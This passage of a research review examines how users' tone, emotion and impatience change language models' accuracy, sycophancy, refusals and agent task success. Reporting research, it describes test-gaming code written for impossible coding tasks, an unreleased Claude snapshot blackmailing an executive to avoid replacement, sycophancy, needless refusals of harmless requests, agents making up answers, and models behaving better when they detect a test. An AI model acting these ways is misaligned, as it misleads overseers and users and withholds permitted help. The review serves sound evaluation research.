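All four significant differences were in philosophy or law. Compared with neutral wording, very rude wording lowered philosophy scores by 3.1 points for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 points for Llama, and lowered Llama's law score by 1.9 points. Very polite wording lowered GPT-4o mini's philosophy score by 2.1 points. When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects, most of the differences were no longer significant, though rudeness still lowered Llama's score across the humanities by 1.9 points. They concluded that the models were broadly robust, which fits their data, but might be weaker on questions that need interpretation.

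### Six emotions on six benchmarks

Besides being rude to the model, testers also express feelings about other things. Zhao and colleagues tested prefixes expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise, such as "I feel like crying over this mess." Most were five to eight words long. They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks: school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult general reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), medical exams (MedQA), yes-or-no questions about a short passage (BoolQ), everyday science and common sense (OpenBookQA), and social situations (SocialIQA).

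For most combinations of model, benchmark and emotion, accuracy with an emotional prefix stayed close to accuracy without one. Scores in mathematics and medicine changed least. OpenBookQA scores tended to drop slightly, and some emotions lowered some models' scores on BIG-Bench Hard. Effects varied most on SocialIQA, where models have to infer what people want or how they will react, and the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's. The prefix may interfere most with these questions because a model could take it as part of the situation it has to interpret.

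Stating an emotion more strongly changed accuracy on the medical questions only modestly, and not always downwards. Zhao and colleagues tried "I am angry", "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry", and did the same for the other emotions. The medical questions were among the least sensitive to tone, so intensity may still matter for social reasoning.

The four graduate students' handwritten prefixes gave much the same results as GPT-4o's. In the published examples, the students' prefixes are calmer. For anger, one student wrote "I'm frustrated by this ethical dilemma in medical practice", while GPT-4o wrote "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" The comparison used only one model, Qwen3-14B, and 219 scorable questions. If a tenth of the answers differed between the two kinds of prefix, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, so the experiment can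 rule out a large difference but not a small one.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a small network, EmotionRL, to choose one of the six emotions for each question. On new questions from five of the benchmarks, it matched or beat the average score from using each emotion on every question. They take this as evidence that the effects on single questions are partly predictable. That may be true, but the average is easy to beat, because a network that only learned to avoid the most harmful emotion would also beat it.

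### Tone compared with rewording

For the mathematics benchmark, Zhao and colleagues also placed the emotional sentence in the middle or at the end of the question, which made little difference. They tested paraphrased versions of the question and added a fourth model, GPT-OSS. The ranges below cover the six emotions.

| Model | Original question | With emotional prefix | Paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
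| DeepSeek | 94.97% | 94.62% to 95.42% | 88.36% to 93.47% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | 92.87% to 94.90% | 86.96% to 92.19% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | 94.62% to 95.12% | 87.18% to 93.32% |
| Qwen3 | 93.93% | 93.74% to 94.15% | 86.66% to 92.65% |

An emotional prefix raised or lowered DeepSeek's score by less than half a point, while paraphrasing lowered it by 1.5 to 6.6 points. Every model's best paraphrased score was below its worst score with a prefix. This suggests that a tester's mood can lower scores more by changing how they word the question than by leading them to add an angry remark.

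The paraphrasing result needs some care, however. The paraphrases also differ by emotion, and the table has no emotionally neutral paraphrase, so it doesn't cleanly separate rewording from tone. All four models did worst on the "surprise" paraphrases, by a wide margin. When models from four different developers stumble over the same texts, the texts themselves may be at fault. A paraphrase that drops a number or blurs what the question is asking for no longer matches the answer key, and the model then loses marks for someone else's mistake. (The same can happen when a tired tester retypes a question from memory.)

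According to Kumar and Dobariya, Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that minor changes in format and wording that preserved a prompt's meaning could shift accuracy by up to 76 points on some benchmarks, and that models' rankings under one prompt template were only weakly related to their rankings under another. That is an extreme case, but because wording alone can change scores, a researcher who attributes a two-point change to rudeness should show that an equally long, emotionally flat sentence doesn't cause a similar change.

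### Opposite effects on single questions

Tone can change individual answers even when its average effect on the score is near zero. If an angry sentence turns ten wrong answers right and ten right answers wrong on a 100-question test, the score stays the same although 20 results have changed.

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 very difficult science questions from a benchmark called GPQA Diamond. Each question had two versions, one beginning with "Please answer the following question" and the other with "I order you to answer the following question", and each model answered each version 100 times. GPT-4o showed no significant difference overall, but its success rate differed between the versions by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 in the opposite direction on another.

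Repeated runs are appropriate here because the claim concerns those particular questions. With 100 runs per version, differences of that size are very unlikely to be due to chance, even though Meincke and colleagues picked out the largest of 198 differences. But the two openings differ in wording as well as politeness, and a different polite opening might have affected different questions.

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, tested threats, bribes and emotional appeals on five models from OpenAI and Google. The eight additions to the prompt included "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" and the career sentence from EmotionPrompt. On GPQA Diamond, only five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were significant, and the effects were small. Across the study's two benchmarks, scores on single questions again moved by up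 to 36 points in one direction and 35 in the other.

Two prompts were exceptions to the small average effects. A story about a mother with cancer and a billion-dollar reward raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on a set of engineering questions by almost ten points, but had no comparable effect elsewhere. A fake email threatening to shut the model down sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on those questions because they responded to the email instead of answering.

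Evaluators can therefore trust a total score more than the scores for individual subjects. Dobariya and Kumar found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall accuracy varied by only 1.3 points between tones, while its accuracy on law, formal logic and three other subjects varied by 18 to 23 points. Each subject had only ten questions, so those differences amount to about two questions per subject, and a repeat test might find different subjects sensitive to tone. An evaluation that depends on a handful of critical questions, such as whether a model can carry out one dangerous step, has too few questions for opposite effects to cancel out.

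### When a model does the grading

All of these experiments have an answer key. For open-ended answers, tone could change the quality of the reply, the strictness of the grader, or both. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) rated 22,500 prompt-response pairs in three languages for qualities such as clarity, depth and conciseness, and found that the effect of politeness depended on the language and the model.

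Evaluators also use language models as graders, and the tone of the grading instructions can change how strictly these models grade. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) examined models that judge how relevant a text is to a query. A DeepSeek model was lenient when the instructions were neutral and stricter when they were very polite or very rude. Its agreement with the reference labels rose at both extremes, probably because those labels were strict. With more lenient labels, agreement could have fallen instead. The paper suggests that such shifts could explain why some studies find that rudeness helps and others find that it hurts. Rankings changed much less than absolute grades, so these shifts matter most when a score has to pass a fixed threshold.

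### The models and tones tested

The newest of these accuracy tests date from 2026, but they mostly use small or older models, and none includes a flagship model from late 2026. A stronger model isn't necessarily immune to tone. GPT-5-nano lost eleven points to threats on the harder 570 questions, although it scored above 99% in every tone on Dobariya and Kumar's 50 questions. Dobariya and Kumar took those high scores as a sign that more advanced models are "impervious to tones", and insults that severely lowered Llama 2's scores had little effect on GPT-4's. But an easy test can't show whether tone affects a model, because hardly any of the model's answers are borderline enough to change. To test today's best models, researchers would need questions that those models often get wrong.

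The experiments also focus on tones that people rarely use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified how users addressed an AI in 250,000 conversations and found that 81.5% were blunt (terse commands without softening language), 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. If rudeness lowered a model's score by eleven points in 0.9% of conversations, its average over all users would fall by about a tenth of a point. The drop would be larger in an evaluation where one irritable tester wrote a third of the prompts. The comparison between a bare command and an ordinary polite request is more relevant to most users, and the average differences there are small. But tests that ask a single question can't show what happens when a blunt user has to keep correcting the model over twenty messages.

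## Does a user's tone change how safely a model behaves?

Tone has little effect on most accuracy scores, but it may matter more for safety, where the right response can depend on the user's state. If someone asks about painkiller doses and mentions that life feels hopeless, there is good reason for a model to answer more cautiously, so a change in behaviour is not always a fault. But a tester's passing mood misleads evaluators when it changes a score that others will read as a fixed property of the model.

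Researchers have tested how users' tone affects four behaviours: agreeing with false beliefs, producing toxic language, refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In the clearest effect so far, one small model refused harmless requests four times as often when the user expressed distress.

### Agreement with false beliefs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the largest of these tests of emotion and sycophancy in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They gave five models 1,625 questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions the user stated a wrong answer. In others the user also expressed sadness, anger or happiness, for example by writing "I'm feeling down about everything lately."

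Users' emotions hardly affected the accuracy of the ordinary versions of the five models. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives the figures for each model. Stating a false belief lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.4 percentage points. Adding an emotion changed accuracy by at most another 2.5 points, so the false belief mattered more than the emotion. If a tenth of the answers changed between two versions of the prompt, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points either way, and most of the emotional effects are smaller than that. Happiness had the most consistent effect, lowering accuracy for all five models by an average of 1.6 points. Anger made practically no difference on average.

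Ibrahim and colleagues then trained a warmer version of each model. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a caring and supportive style, keeping the content the same, and trained the models on the result. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a user who stated a false belief also expressed an emotion.

| Model | Original: anger | Original: happiness | Original: sadness | Warm: anger | Warm: happiness | Warm: sadness |
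| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B | −0.7 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −3.9 | −10.1 |
| Llama-70B | +1.6 | −1.4 | +0.2 | −2.5 | −3.7 | −5.5 |
| Mistral Small | −0.1 | −2.3 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −2.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen-32B | −0.6 | −2.5 | −2.1 | −9.0 | −3.8 | −16.4 |
| GPT-4o | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

When users expressed sadness, the warm versions of Qwen and both Llamas became much less accurate, but GPT-4o barely changed. Ibrahim and colleagues pooled the models and looked at questions in which users stated no belief. Warm versions made 7.4 points more errors than the originals in neutral conversation and 11.9 points more when users expressed sadness. Anger and happiness didn't widen that gap significantly. Retraining itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because when they trained Qwen on cold rewrites of the same conversations, sadness raised its error rate by only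 about two points.

A user's sadness thus changes the accuracy gap between the two versions. Warm Qwen is 13 points less accurate than the original on neutral messages that state a false belief, and almost 28 points less accurate on sad ones. A team of cheerful or businesslike testers would find the loss of accuracy but underestimate it for the users most likely to seek comfort from a chatbot.

A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) can produce this pattern without retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues also gave Llama-70B a system prompt telling it to be warm. When users expressed false beliefs, its accuracy rose by half a point if the messages were neutral but fell by 3.7 points if they were sad. A company that tests a new system prompt only with neutral messages could miss this drop.

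Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, report that positive emotion makes GPT-4o mini more sycophantic and very slightly more accurate. They asked it for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without an emotional sentence, and had it pick the more positive of the two replies. A score of 0.5 means the emotional sentence made no difference. Encouraging sentences written by GPT-4o mini scored between 0.61 and 0.73. Those written by people scored 0.53 on arguments, 0.48 on mathematics and 0.39 on poems, so on poems they made the feedback less positive.

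The human-written sentences are closer to what testers would type, but there were only 17 across four emotions. The largest shift came from machine-written expressions of insecurity, which led to less positive feedback in roughly three quarters of comparisons. That is surprising if models tend to comfort insecure users. Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests, and the same model wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers. A model can also be friendly about a poem and still point out its faults, so a cheerful reply isn't necessarily sycophantic.

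In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, Bardol (2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4, each in neutral, positive and negative versions, and had it label its own answers as positive, neutral or negative. It labelled 35% of its answers to the negative versions as positive, compared with 15% for the neutral versions. Bardol calls this "emotional rebound" and suggests that GPT-4 shifts into a comforting mode when users sound negative.

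The wording of the questions allows a simpler explanation. One positive version was "It's obvious that coffee improves concentration, isn't it?", while the negative version called the claim dubious and asked whether GPT-4 agreed. These are leading questions, so the user's apparent belief changes along with the tone. GPT-4 also had to judge whether its answer was affirmative, and an answer that amounts to "yes, that is dubious" could count as positive. In that case, some of the rebound would be agreement with a sceptic.

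Bardol also found that the effect nearly disappeared on sensitive topics such as justice and drugs. A measure of how much answers differed between positive and negative versions was 1.43 for everyday questions and 0.53 for sensitive ones. But another table in the paper shows a large difference for sensitive questions, with negative answers to 67% of the negative versions and none of the positive ones. The paper also gives two different counts of negative answers to negative prompts, 6 of 52 and 14 of 52. Safety training may well make answers on sensitive topics more uniform, but these data can't establish that.

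### Toxic language

Patel and colleagues report that adding emotional sentences to prompts slightly lowered the toxicity scores of replies for all four emotions they tested, including anger. The prompts were 8,000 snippets of web text from a collection built to study toxic language. The largest drop, from 0.2915 to 0.2860 on a scale from 0 to 1, came from machine-written angry sentences. With human-written sentences, no score changed by more than 0.0005.

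According to the paper's description, however, GPT-4o mini rated the toxicity of the prompts, not its replies. One of the angry sentences begins "This is a bit annoying", which is mild compared with much of what people write online. Adding a mild sentence to an offensive snippet could make the whole text look slightly less offensive, whatever the model would have replied. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an angry tester gets more toxic answers. To find out, researchers would have to score the replies alone, preferably with a grader that can't see the user's message.

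### Refusal of harmful requests

To test how a user's distress affects refusals, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, placed a first-person statement of distress before each of 512 harmful and harmless requests from standard safety benchmarks, leaving the request itself unchanged. Human annotators and GPT-4o checked a sample to confirm that the statement hadn't changed what the user was asking for or how risky it was. The paper reports refusal rates for half of the requests, on two small open models.

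Adding distress to harmful requests hardly changed how often the models answered them. Llama-3.1-8B answered none with or without it, and Qwen3-8B went from answering 0% to 0.5%, or about one request. This is only partly reassuring, because the models already refused every harmful request in its plain form, so few can have been borderline enough for tone to matter.

According to Miao and colleagues, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) found that text designed to induce stress can make models comply with harmful requests more often. Bardol cites Vinay and colleagues (2025), who found models more willing to write disinformation for polite users than for rude ones. If that holds generally, an irritable red-teamer would find fewer failures than a courteous one and make the model look safer than it is.

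Speech allows a cleaner test because a speaker can change tone without changing the words. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) used spoken harmful requests that varied in emotion but kept the same content and speaker characteristics. Some emotions led to far more unsafe responses than others. The risk was often greatest at moderate emotional intensity, so an evaluation that compares only neutral and extreme voices could miss the worst results.

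Warmth training, which made several models more sensitive to sadness, had little effect on refusals of harmful requests. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the refusal rates of the warm and original versions differed by less than two percentage points on a benchmark of such requests. The researchers didn't break these rates down by the user's emotion, so warm models may refuse sad users less often, or more often.

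### Needless refusal of harmless requests

Miao and colleagues counted how often a model gave no substantive answer to a harmless request. When the user sounded distressed, this rate rose from 5.7% to 22.9% for Qwen and from 18.2% to 21.4% for Llama. The test contained 128 harmless requests, so Llama's increase amounts to only a handful of them and could be chance. Qwen's increase is far too large to be chance.

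In one published example, a user asks how to construct a fictional story that resembles a deception. Llama gives step-by-step advice when the user first says they feel calm and balanced. When the user instead starts by reporting racing thoughts and deep distress, Llama refuses and suggests a mental health professional. The two openings are about the same length, so the extra text doesn't explain the difference.

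A reply that only comforts the user counts as a failure to answer, while one that also answers the question does not. Automated tests that search for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss the replies that only comfort and understate the effect of distress. The exact rate also depends on who annotates the replies. In a separate annotation of 128 distressed harmless requests, Qwen left 18 unanswered (14%), well below 22.9% but still more than double the rate without distress.

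Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a similar effect with negative sentences of the kind used in EmotionPrompt. The sentence that most changed the internal state of Llama 3.1-8B raised refusals by 30% across three benchmarks. One benchmark consists of harmful requests, and the other two mainly test for excessive caution. At baseline, Llama refused about 87% of requests on the first and 20% and 8% on the others, so refusals of harmful requests could rise by only about 13 points. If the 30% is an equally weighted average, more than half of the extra refusals must have come from the other two benchmarks, whether 30% means percentage points or a relative increase.

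A distressed tester checking whether Qwen is overcautious would therefore report four times as many unanswered harmless requests as a calm tester would. If the two testers each tested a different model, the difference in their moods could reverse the models' ranking.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism by which emotion could change a model's behaviour. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's older models, and started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

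They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token (a word or part of a word) onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then. To get each emotion's vector, a direction in the space of possible activations, they averaged over all the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. Finally, they removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text.

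The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they have taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and only the dose varies. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active. This doesn't show that Claude feels fear, and Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings don't imply subjective experience.

The study found that Claude represents a tester's anger separately from anger in its own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages to which a good assistant would respond with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user complains that the last response was "completely unhelpful". They measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again just before the reply began, and the two sets of readings correlated at only 0.11. After criticism, the model's activations moved towards calm before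 it began to reply. Readings just before the reply also predicted its emotional content better (a correlation of 0.87) than readings from the user's message did (0.59).

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model is running. Anthropic's summary of the study (2026) gives results for coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one task, Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It wrote a shortcut that exploited a mathematical property shared by all the test lists, so the function passed the tests but wouldn't work on other lists. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt and fell once the cheat had passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating on such tasks, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

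The other experiment used a fictional company where Claude worked as an email assistant. It learned from the emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised that rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The released model rarely behaves this way.

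Other vectors had less straightforward effects. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Calm isn't safer in every respect. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the study linked "calm", "happy" and "loving" to sycophancy, and suppressing such positive vectors reduced it but made the model harsher.

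### From steering to an angry message

These experiments show a path by which emotion could affect safety, but not how much an angry tester would change a score. Steering puts a chosen amount of "desperate" directly into the network, whereas a tester can only type. As a rough approximation,

effect of a message = shift in the vector caused by the message × change in behaviour per unit of shift.

Steering measures only the second factor. Suppose a shift of ten units raises cheating by 50 percentage points and the effect is proportional. If an angry message causes a shift of half a unit, cheating rises by 2.5 percentage points. If the message instead makes the model prepare a calm reply, as criticism did in the experiment with eight messages, cheating may fall. The effect of "angry" on blackmail also gives reason to doubt that effects are proportional.

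The situations that activated "desperate" also had little to do with a rude user. Repeated failure activated it in the coding tasks, and an imminent shutdown, along with desperate emails from other people, activated it in the blackmail scenario. A polite tester could create such pressure by setting an impossible deadline, while an insult in an otherwise easy task might not create any.

Results from Claude can't simply be applied to other developers' models. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found that Google's Gemma and Gemini models reliably produced distress-like replies in several test set-ups. It also speculates that future models might refuse safety-critical instructions from users they perceive as hostile.

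Miao and colleagues come closer to closing the gap because they started from written messages. They measured how far distress moved activations in a region of the network associated with refusal, then reversed that shift. This lowered Qwen's refusal rate for harmless requests from 22.9% to 18.8%, removing about a quarter of the roughly 17 points that distress had added. Distress may have caused the rest of the increase in ways their method didn't capture. A reversal ten times as large as the measured shift lowered the rate to 7.3%, but a change that large could reduce refusals for reasons unrelated to distress.

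Sun and colleagues measured a similar shift using two dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is). They found that words that tend to start refusals, like "I can't", lie further towards the unpleasant, low-arousal side of the model's internal space than words that tend to start compliant answers, like "Here". A shift in that direction therefore makes the model more likely to start its answer with a refusal. All the negative sentences they tested caused such a shift.

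In their experiments, steering towards low arousal increased refusals and steering towards high arousal reduced them. Yet distressed messages increased refusals in Miao and colleagues' experiment, even though distress is a high-arousal emotion in people. The emotion a user expresses may not produce the same state in the model, so it is easy to guess wrong about a message's effect from steering results. Strong steering can also disrupt a model's outputs in ways that a message wouldn't. At the strongest settings for Llama, 29% to 71% of outputs under arousal steering no longer resembled its normal text.

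Negative emotion can make a model's behavior more or less safe. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) imposed emotional states on models and found 52.7% less safety risk in an unpleasant (low-valence) state than in a neutral one, and 21.7% less in a low-arousal state. Desperation is also unpleasant, yet it increased blackmail and cheating in Claude. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models differ.

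A direct test would put calm, angry and desperate messages into the same blackmail or coding scenario, without steering, and record both the vectors and the behaviour. The messages would have to differ in tone but not in pressure, since an angry user who also shortens the deadline changes both.

### Do emotionless messages look like a test?

Scripted messages give every model the same tone, but their lack of emotion could help a model detect that it is in a test. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would then look safer with scripts than with real users. Whether flat tone alone has this effect is an open question, and comparing refusal rates between calm and emotional messages can't answer it. If a model refuses more harmful requests in the flat version, the tone may have changed how it handled the request, or it may have made the conversation look like an evaluation.

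Most users in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* were blunt, so a short, unemotional message should look ordinary on its own. An evaluation script may stand out more for its complete sentences, neatly supplied facts and lack of typos. Emotional scripts can look artificial too. An angry outburst before a medical exam question might look at least as odd to a model as the question alone.

Researchers could separate the explanations by varying tone and realism independently. They would use both flat and emotional messages, some from real conversations and some written for a test, with the same request in each. After each reply, or in a separate copy of the conversation, they could ask the model how likely it was that the conversation was an evaluation. If flat tone raised that estimate even among the real messages, it would be acting as a cue that the conversation was a test. The model's answer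 is an imperfect measure, because its behaviour may respond to signs of a test that it doesn't mention when asked.

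## What do impatience, anger and terse messages do over a whole conversation?

Most tone experiments score a single answer to a single question. In a conversation, each message depends on the ones before it, so a small disadvantage can grow. Suppose a customer-service task takes ten exchanges and fails if any of them goes wrong. If each exchange goes right 98% of the time, the task succeeds 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). At 95% per exchange, it succeeds only 60% of the time. Real conversations fail less easily because either side can correct a mistake, but corrections take more messages, and an impatient user may leave before writing them.

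A customer who bought two lamps and wants to return one may type only "return lamp", so the chatbot has to ask which lamp or guess. If she adds an insult, it may apologise instead of asking, and if she is in a hurry, she may close the window before it asks. A wrong guess can also anger a customer who was only terse. Her anger is then partly a mediator, because the chatbot helped cause the mood that lowers its score.

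Most of the evidence comes from simulated users talking to agents, which are models that can use software tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund. When the conversation ends, an automatic check compares the shop's database with the correct result.

### Angry, impatient and vague customers

*ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has 53 tasks based on real customer-service conversations about household goods. One experiment used 20 of these tasks and varied whether the simulated customer was calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. Alibaba's Qwen-Max played the customer, and GPT-4o was the agent. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the task.

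| | Calm and clear | Angry and clear | Calm and vague | Angry and vague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | 58.3% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Impatient | 48.1% | 46.6% | 45.0% | 40.0% |

Compared with the calm, patient and clear customer, anger alone lowered scores by 3.3 points, impatience alone by 10.2 and vagueness alone by 13.3. Averaged over all the combinations, the drops were 2.5 points for anger, 5.9 for impatience and 8.3 for vagueness.

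This suggests that missing information does more damage than hostile words. Wang and colleagues explain that impatient customers left before giving the agent what it needed, and that vague ones didn't supply the product terms for its searches. They say anger led the agent to make up an answer instead of looking it up. They don't report how often any of this happened.

Together, the three traits lowered scores by 18.3 points, less than the 26.8-point sum of their separate effects. When the customer was calm but vague, impatience made no difference, perhaps because vague customers don't supply the missing facts even if they stay longer.

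Twenty tasks are too few to settle most of these comparisons. If the change in success rate between two kinds of customer varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the average change is about 14 points either way, and only the drop for all three traits together exceeds it. Wang and colleagues also picked these tasks because the customer's personality had a significant influence on them. If personality made no difference to the other 33 tasks, the drop of 18.3 points would shrink to 6.9 over the full set.

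### Apologies and the step limit

In the shopping experiment, an impatient customer could leave before giving all the facts. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, separated anger from missing information. Their software tracked which facts the simulated user had given and made sure the agent received every fact before the conversation ended. If a check found a fact missing, they reran the conversation.

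They tested five models on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about trains, hotels and restaurants, and on 157 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. Each model tried each task four times. The averages over the five models were:

| Simulated user | Booking tasks | Airline and retail tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 61.0% | 29.7% |
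| Impatient | 55.1% | 26.8% |
| Sends fragments | 49.5% | 27.8% |
| Chats about other things | 46.6% | 22.7% |

Impatience lowered success rates by about six points on bookings and three on the other tasks, even though the agents eventually got every fact. The size of the drop varied widely between models. On bookings, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell only from 92.7% to 90.7%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 62.6% to 47.5%.

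All five models apologised much more to impatient users. On bookings, the share of messages containing an apology rose from 1% to 14% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 16% to 35% for Llama. Each agent had 30 steps per task, and replies used up steps just as searches did. Shim and colleagues argue that apologies delayed the work, which annoyed the user further and led the agent to apologise again, until it ran out of steps. Llama failed by exceeding the step limit in 22% of bookings with cooperative users and 35% with impatient ones.

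This can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1-nano apologised to impatient users about as often as Llama did, yet its success rate on bookings rose from 23.6% to 26.7%. Shim and colleagues also repeated the booking test with a limit of 50 steps for two of the models. For one of them, Qwen3-30B, impatience lowered its score by 7.3 points under the old limit and by 6.8 under the new one.

The models also faced different amounts of anger. The simulated user could lose patience only when the agent reported a failure or was slow to finish after receiving all the facts. Each of these events made an outburst more likely, so strong agents gave the user fewer reasons to get angry. GPT-4.1-mini may look robust partly because it rarely faced an angry user.

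The main results also leave out one large effect of impatience. In earlier trials, agents could transfer a customer to a human. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 17 of 240 conversations with cooperative users and 87 of 240 with impatient ones. Shim and colleagues removed the option because agents used it so often that it would have dominated the results. A shop might want its chatbot to hand over angry customers, or might have to hire more staff to handle them.

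On bookings, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell 2.0 points with impatient users, 4.5 with users who wrote in fragments, and 12.6 with users who did both, which is more than the sum of the two separate drops. In ECom-Bench the effects overlapped instead, so there is no general rule for adding them up.

### Impatient and anxious users in AgentWorld

A slow conversation can still succeed. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-support agent based on GPT-5.2 with four simulated personalities: impatient, analytical, aggressive and anxious. They ran each of 19 combinations of task and personality once, and a language model graded the conversations.

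For one task, paying pending bills, the impatient user finished in three steps, while the anxious user kept asking for clarification and used all 15 steps. The grader scored the impatient user's conversation 0.95 for completeness and the anxious user's 0.42. But when Agarwal and colleagues reran each combination 16 times and checked only whether the agent had reached the goal, it succeeded every time with both users.

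The grader also failed the impatient user's conversation on another task, listing recent transactions, although the agent reached the goal in all 16 reruns. Over all the tasks, the agent succeeded in 64 of 64 reruns with impatient users, 78 of 80 with anxious ones, 77 of 80 with analytical ones and 75 of 80 with aggressive ones. So personality affected how the conversations went and how the grader scored them, but hardly affected whether the work got done. (The reruns used a stronger model to play the user, which may account for some of the difference.)

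Two studies of "impatience" can test quite different behaviour. The "impatient" user in AgentWorld was described as very extraverted and emotionally volatile, which doesn't imply quitting early. In ECom-Bench, impatience lowered the score by ten points and, if Wang and colleagues are right, this was largely because the customer quit early.

### Message length and missing information

A short message can still be complete. "Book train, 2" contains the same request as "I want to reserve a train for 2 people". Shim and colleagues' fragmentary users wrote short messages like "Book train, 2", and sometimes also sent a message before finishing it, such as "I want to res". They supplied the missing facts later.

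With these users, the five models scored an average of 11.5 points lower on bookings but only 1.9 points lower on airline and retail tasks. Qwen3-30B fell from 48.3% to 26.1% on bookings and rose slightly on the other set. Shim and colleagues suspect that the tools explain the gap. On the airline and retail tasks, each agent had the full instructions for its tools from the start. On bookings it had to look them up, and with fragmentary users most models guessed more often at how the tools worked. Terse messages may therefore do the most harm when an agent already lacks information from other sources. The experiment doesn't separate brief messages from broken-off ones, so it can't show the effect of brevity alone.

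The timing of information matters as well as the amount. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Models scored on average 39% lower than when they got the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, scores fell only slightly, so the splitting hadn't lost much information. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to them. A terse tester who eventually supplies every fact may get worse results than one who writes a full paragraph at the start.

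Off-topic talk can also lower the success rate. Shim and colleagues' chatty users gave all the necessary facts but added remarks and questions about other things, such as where to go first on a trip to North America. They caused the largest losses in the study, reducing the success rate by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative users.

The chatty users also complained whenever the agent ignored their remarks. GPT-4.1-nano drew the most complaints and ran out of steps in 44% of bookings with chatty users, compared with 15% with cooperative users. So some of the damage came from the complaints rather than the irrelevant text. With 50 steps instead of 30, Qwen3-30B regained about seven points but remained 13 behind its score with cooperative users. To measure the effect of irrelevant text alone, researchers would need chatty users who don't complain when they are ignored.

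### People who praised, blamed or shouted at ChatGPT

Experiments with real people are rarer, and the best-controlled one reached a different result on anger. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) recruited 200 Americans with supervisory jobs and had them use GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill. After the first draft, each participant asked twice for improvements. They were randomly assigned to tell the model to be proud of its work, blame it, express anger or stay neutral.

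Four raters who didn't know which group each statement came from scored how much it had improved, from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.70 for praise, 3.53 for anger, 3.32 for blame and 2.84 for neutral requests. Only praise and anger did significantly better than neutral wording. The overall difference between groups remained after Bernays and colleagues adjusted for the length of participants' messages, so people in the emotional groups didn't do better just by writing more.

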